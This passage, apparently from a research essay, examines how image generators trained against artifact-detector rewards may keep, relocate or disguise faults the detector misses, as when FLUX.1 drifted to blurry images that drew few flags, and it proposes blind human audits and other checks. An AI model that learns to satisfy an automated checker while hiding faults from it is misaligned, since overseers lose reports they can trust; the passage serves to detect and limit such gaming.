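loss = average confidence over pixels with confidence above 0.1

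A fault that the detector scores at 0.05 therefore adds nothing to the loss. The detector also excludes faults that take complex reasoning to recognise, such as objects floating without support, so the loss does not directly penalise them.

Wang and colleagues counted an image as having an artifact if the detector's highest confidence was above 0.5. They also asked 24 people to compare images from before and after training and choose the better one for artifacts. The detector's figures can be turned into a prediction for these choices. If people chose the image without artifacts, and chose at random when both or neither had them,

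trained version's win rate = 50% + (share with artifacts before − share after) / 2

| Generator | Images with artifacts, according to the detector | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 82.7% → 22.0% | 80% | 64% |
| SDXL | 55.3% → 27.5% | 64% | 68% |
| Kolors | 65.3% → 29.3% | 68% | 61% |

People preferred the trained version of all three generators, so the training reduced visible artifacts. For FLUX.1, however, the improvement was much smaller than the detector's figures suggest. The generator may have kept faults that the detector misses, developed new ones or learned to make old faults harder to detect. But people may have missed small artifacts, or judged how bad the faults were instead of whether there were any. The slightly better result for SDXL doesn't suggest an increase in undetected faults.

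Wang and colleagues observed that areas where the detector had low confidence were "not greatly modified" by training, which suggests that a fault in such an area would probably remain. They based this observation on looking at images and didn't count the faults in those areas.

They also trained the generators on HPSv2, a preference reward that doesn't locate artifacts. The share of SDXL images with detected artifacts rose from 55% to 81%, while FLUX.1 and Kolors changed little. The SDXL result is the clearest sign in these studies that artifacts can increase when the reward doesn't target them. A detector flagged these artifacts, though, so some of the increase could be false alarms caused by a change in style.

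A localizer with too many false alarms can cause a different problem. Wang and colleagues also tried a detector trained on older annotations, which marked almost all faces and limbs as faulty. The generator eventually produced blurry images in which the detector marked few faults. FLUX.1's ImageReward score dropped from 1.18 to −0.88. Auditors who count only sharp, recognisable faults might mistake this for an improvement, so they should also judge overall quality.

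### How to test for migration

A direct test would use two copies of one generator. Researchers would train one copy on ratings from people who saw a heatmap and the other on ratings of the same images from people who didn't, then count the background faults in new images from each. If faults rose from 10 to 15 per 100 images with aided ratings and from 10 to 13 with unaided ratings, the heatmap would account for only 2 of the 5 additional faults.

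A better version would vary what the heatmap shows. One group of raters would see the localizer's marks on hands but not on backgrounds, and another group would see the reverse. If the generator trained on each group's ratings then made more of the faults whose marks that group hadn't seen, the missing marks would be the likely cause, because the two groups otherwise did the same task. Training results also vary by chance, so researchers should repeat each version several times.

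People who took no part in the rating should audit the results without an aid. They would see images from the original and trained generators in random order, without knowing which generator made each one, and inspect each image part by part. The prompts should be new to the trained generators. Auditors should also record how many hands appear, since a generator could reduce hand faults by drawing fewer hands.

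Exact locations would be a poor basis for the count. Zhang and colleagues had 16 new people mark faults in images that others had already annotated, and the two groups' boxes matched poorly. With a match defined as an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5, the F1 score was 0.278 for artifacts and 0.409 for prompt mismatches. Auditors could instead assign each fault to a broad area, such as hands or background, and a third person could settle disagreements.

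Using two auditors per image also helps to estimate how many faults both missed:

estimated total = faults A found × faults B found / faults both found

If one auditor finds 60 faults, the other finds 50, and 40 faults appear in both lists, the estimated total is 75. Together they found 70, so about 5 are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the auditors miss faults independently, so it will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to notice.

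Researchers should run the localizer only after the audit, to see which of the confirmed faults it flags. Suppose it flagged 90% of hand faults before training and 50% afterwards. The generator may have learned to make faults that the localizer misses, or training may have removed the faults that were easiest to detect. Comparing the number of hard-to-detect faults before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

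The audit would be large but feasible. Researchers would need about 785 images from each version of the generator to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 15 background faults per 100 images, assuming that faults occur independently. Zhang and colleagues' annotators averaged about 130 seconds per image. At that pace, two auditors would need about 170 hours in total to check the original generator and two trained copies. Distinguishing 13 from 15 faults would require about 5,500 images per version.

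### Ways to limit unflagged faults

After each round of training, a developer could have people search new images without the localizer's help, then update the localizer with the faults they find. It should then learn to find faults that people notice but it had missed, provided there are enough examples. Using the localizer to label its own new training images is cheaper but can reinforce its tendency to miss certain faults. When Wang and colleagues added about a million automatically labelled images, their detector raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more faults.

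Combining rewards reduces a fault only if at least one of them penalises it. If neither HPS nor GDino penalises a duplicated limb, no weighting of the two will. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to an existing setup that combined four rewards, the small model's realism still rose from 0.49 to 0.56. The type of reward therefore matters more than the number. A developer could use an audit to find faults that the current rewards miss, then add a reward that targets them.

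Another option is to discourage changes outside the flagged areas. Xing and colleagues make an image with the original generator, mark its faulty areas with a mask, and make another with the trained generator from the same starting noise. Training then tries to increase

reward − β × amount of change outside the mask

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This addresses migration directly, since adding a fault to a clean background would change it. But it also protects any fault that the mask misses. If the mask leaves out the sixth finger, removing the finger lowers the value that training is trying to increase. The method is therefore safest when the localizer misses little, or when developers care more about preventing new faults than removing old ones.

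A simpler option for developers who collect aided ratings is to withhold the aid on a random half of the images. In the earlier example, raters would then notice 78% of hand faults and 64% of background faults, instead of 86% and 58%. The ratings would be more balanced, though less sensitive to bad hands. Comparing the two halves would also show how the aid changes ratings, so developers could see the imbalance before training a generator on the ratings.

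Stopping training early also limits the damage from an imperfect reward. FLUX.1 kept its quality after three rounds of DiffDoctor training but produced overly smooth images after ten. Adding a standard training loss on real images delayed the smoothing. Developers should decide when to stop by having people inspect whole images, not by relying on the reward.
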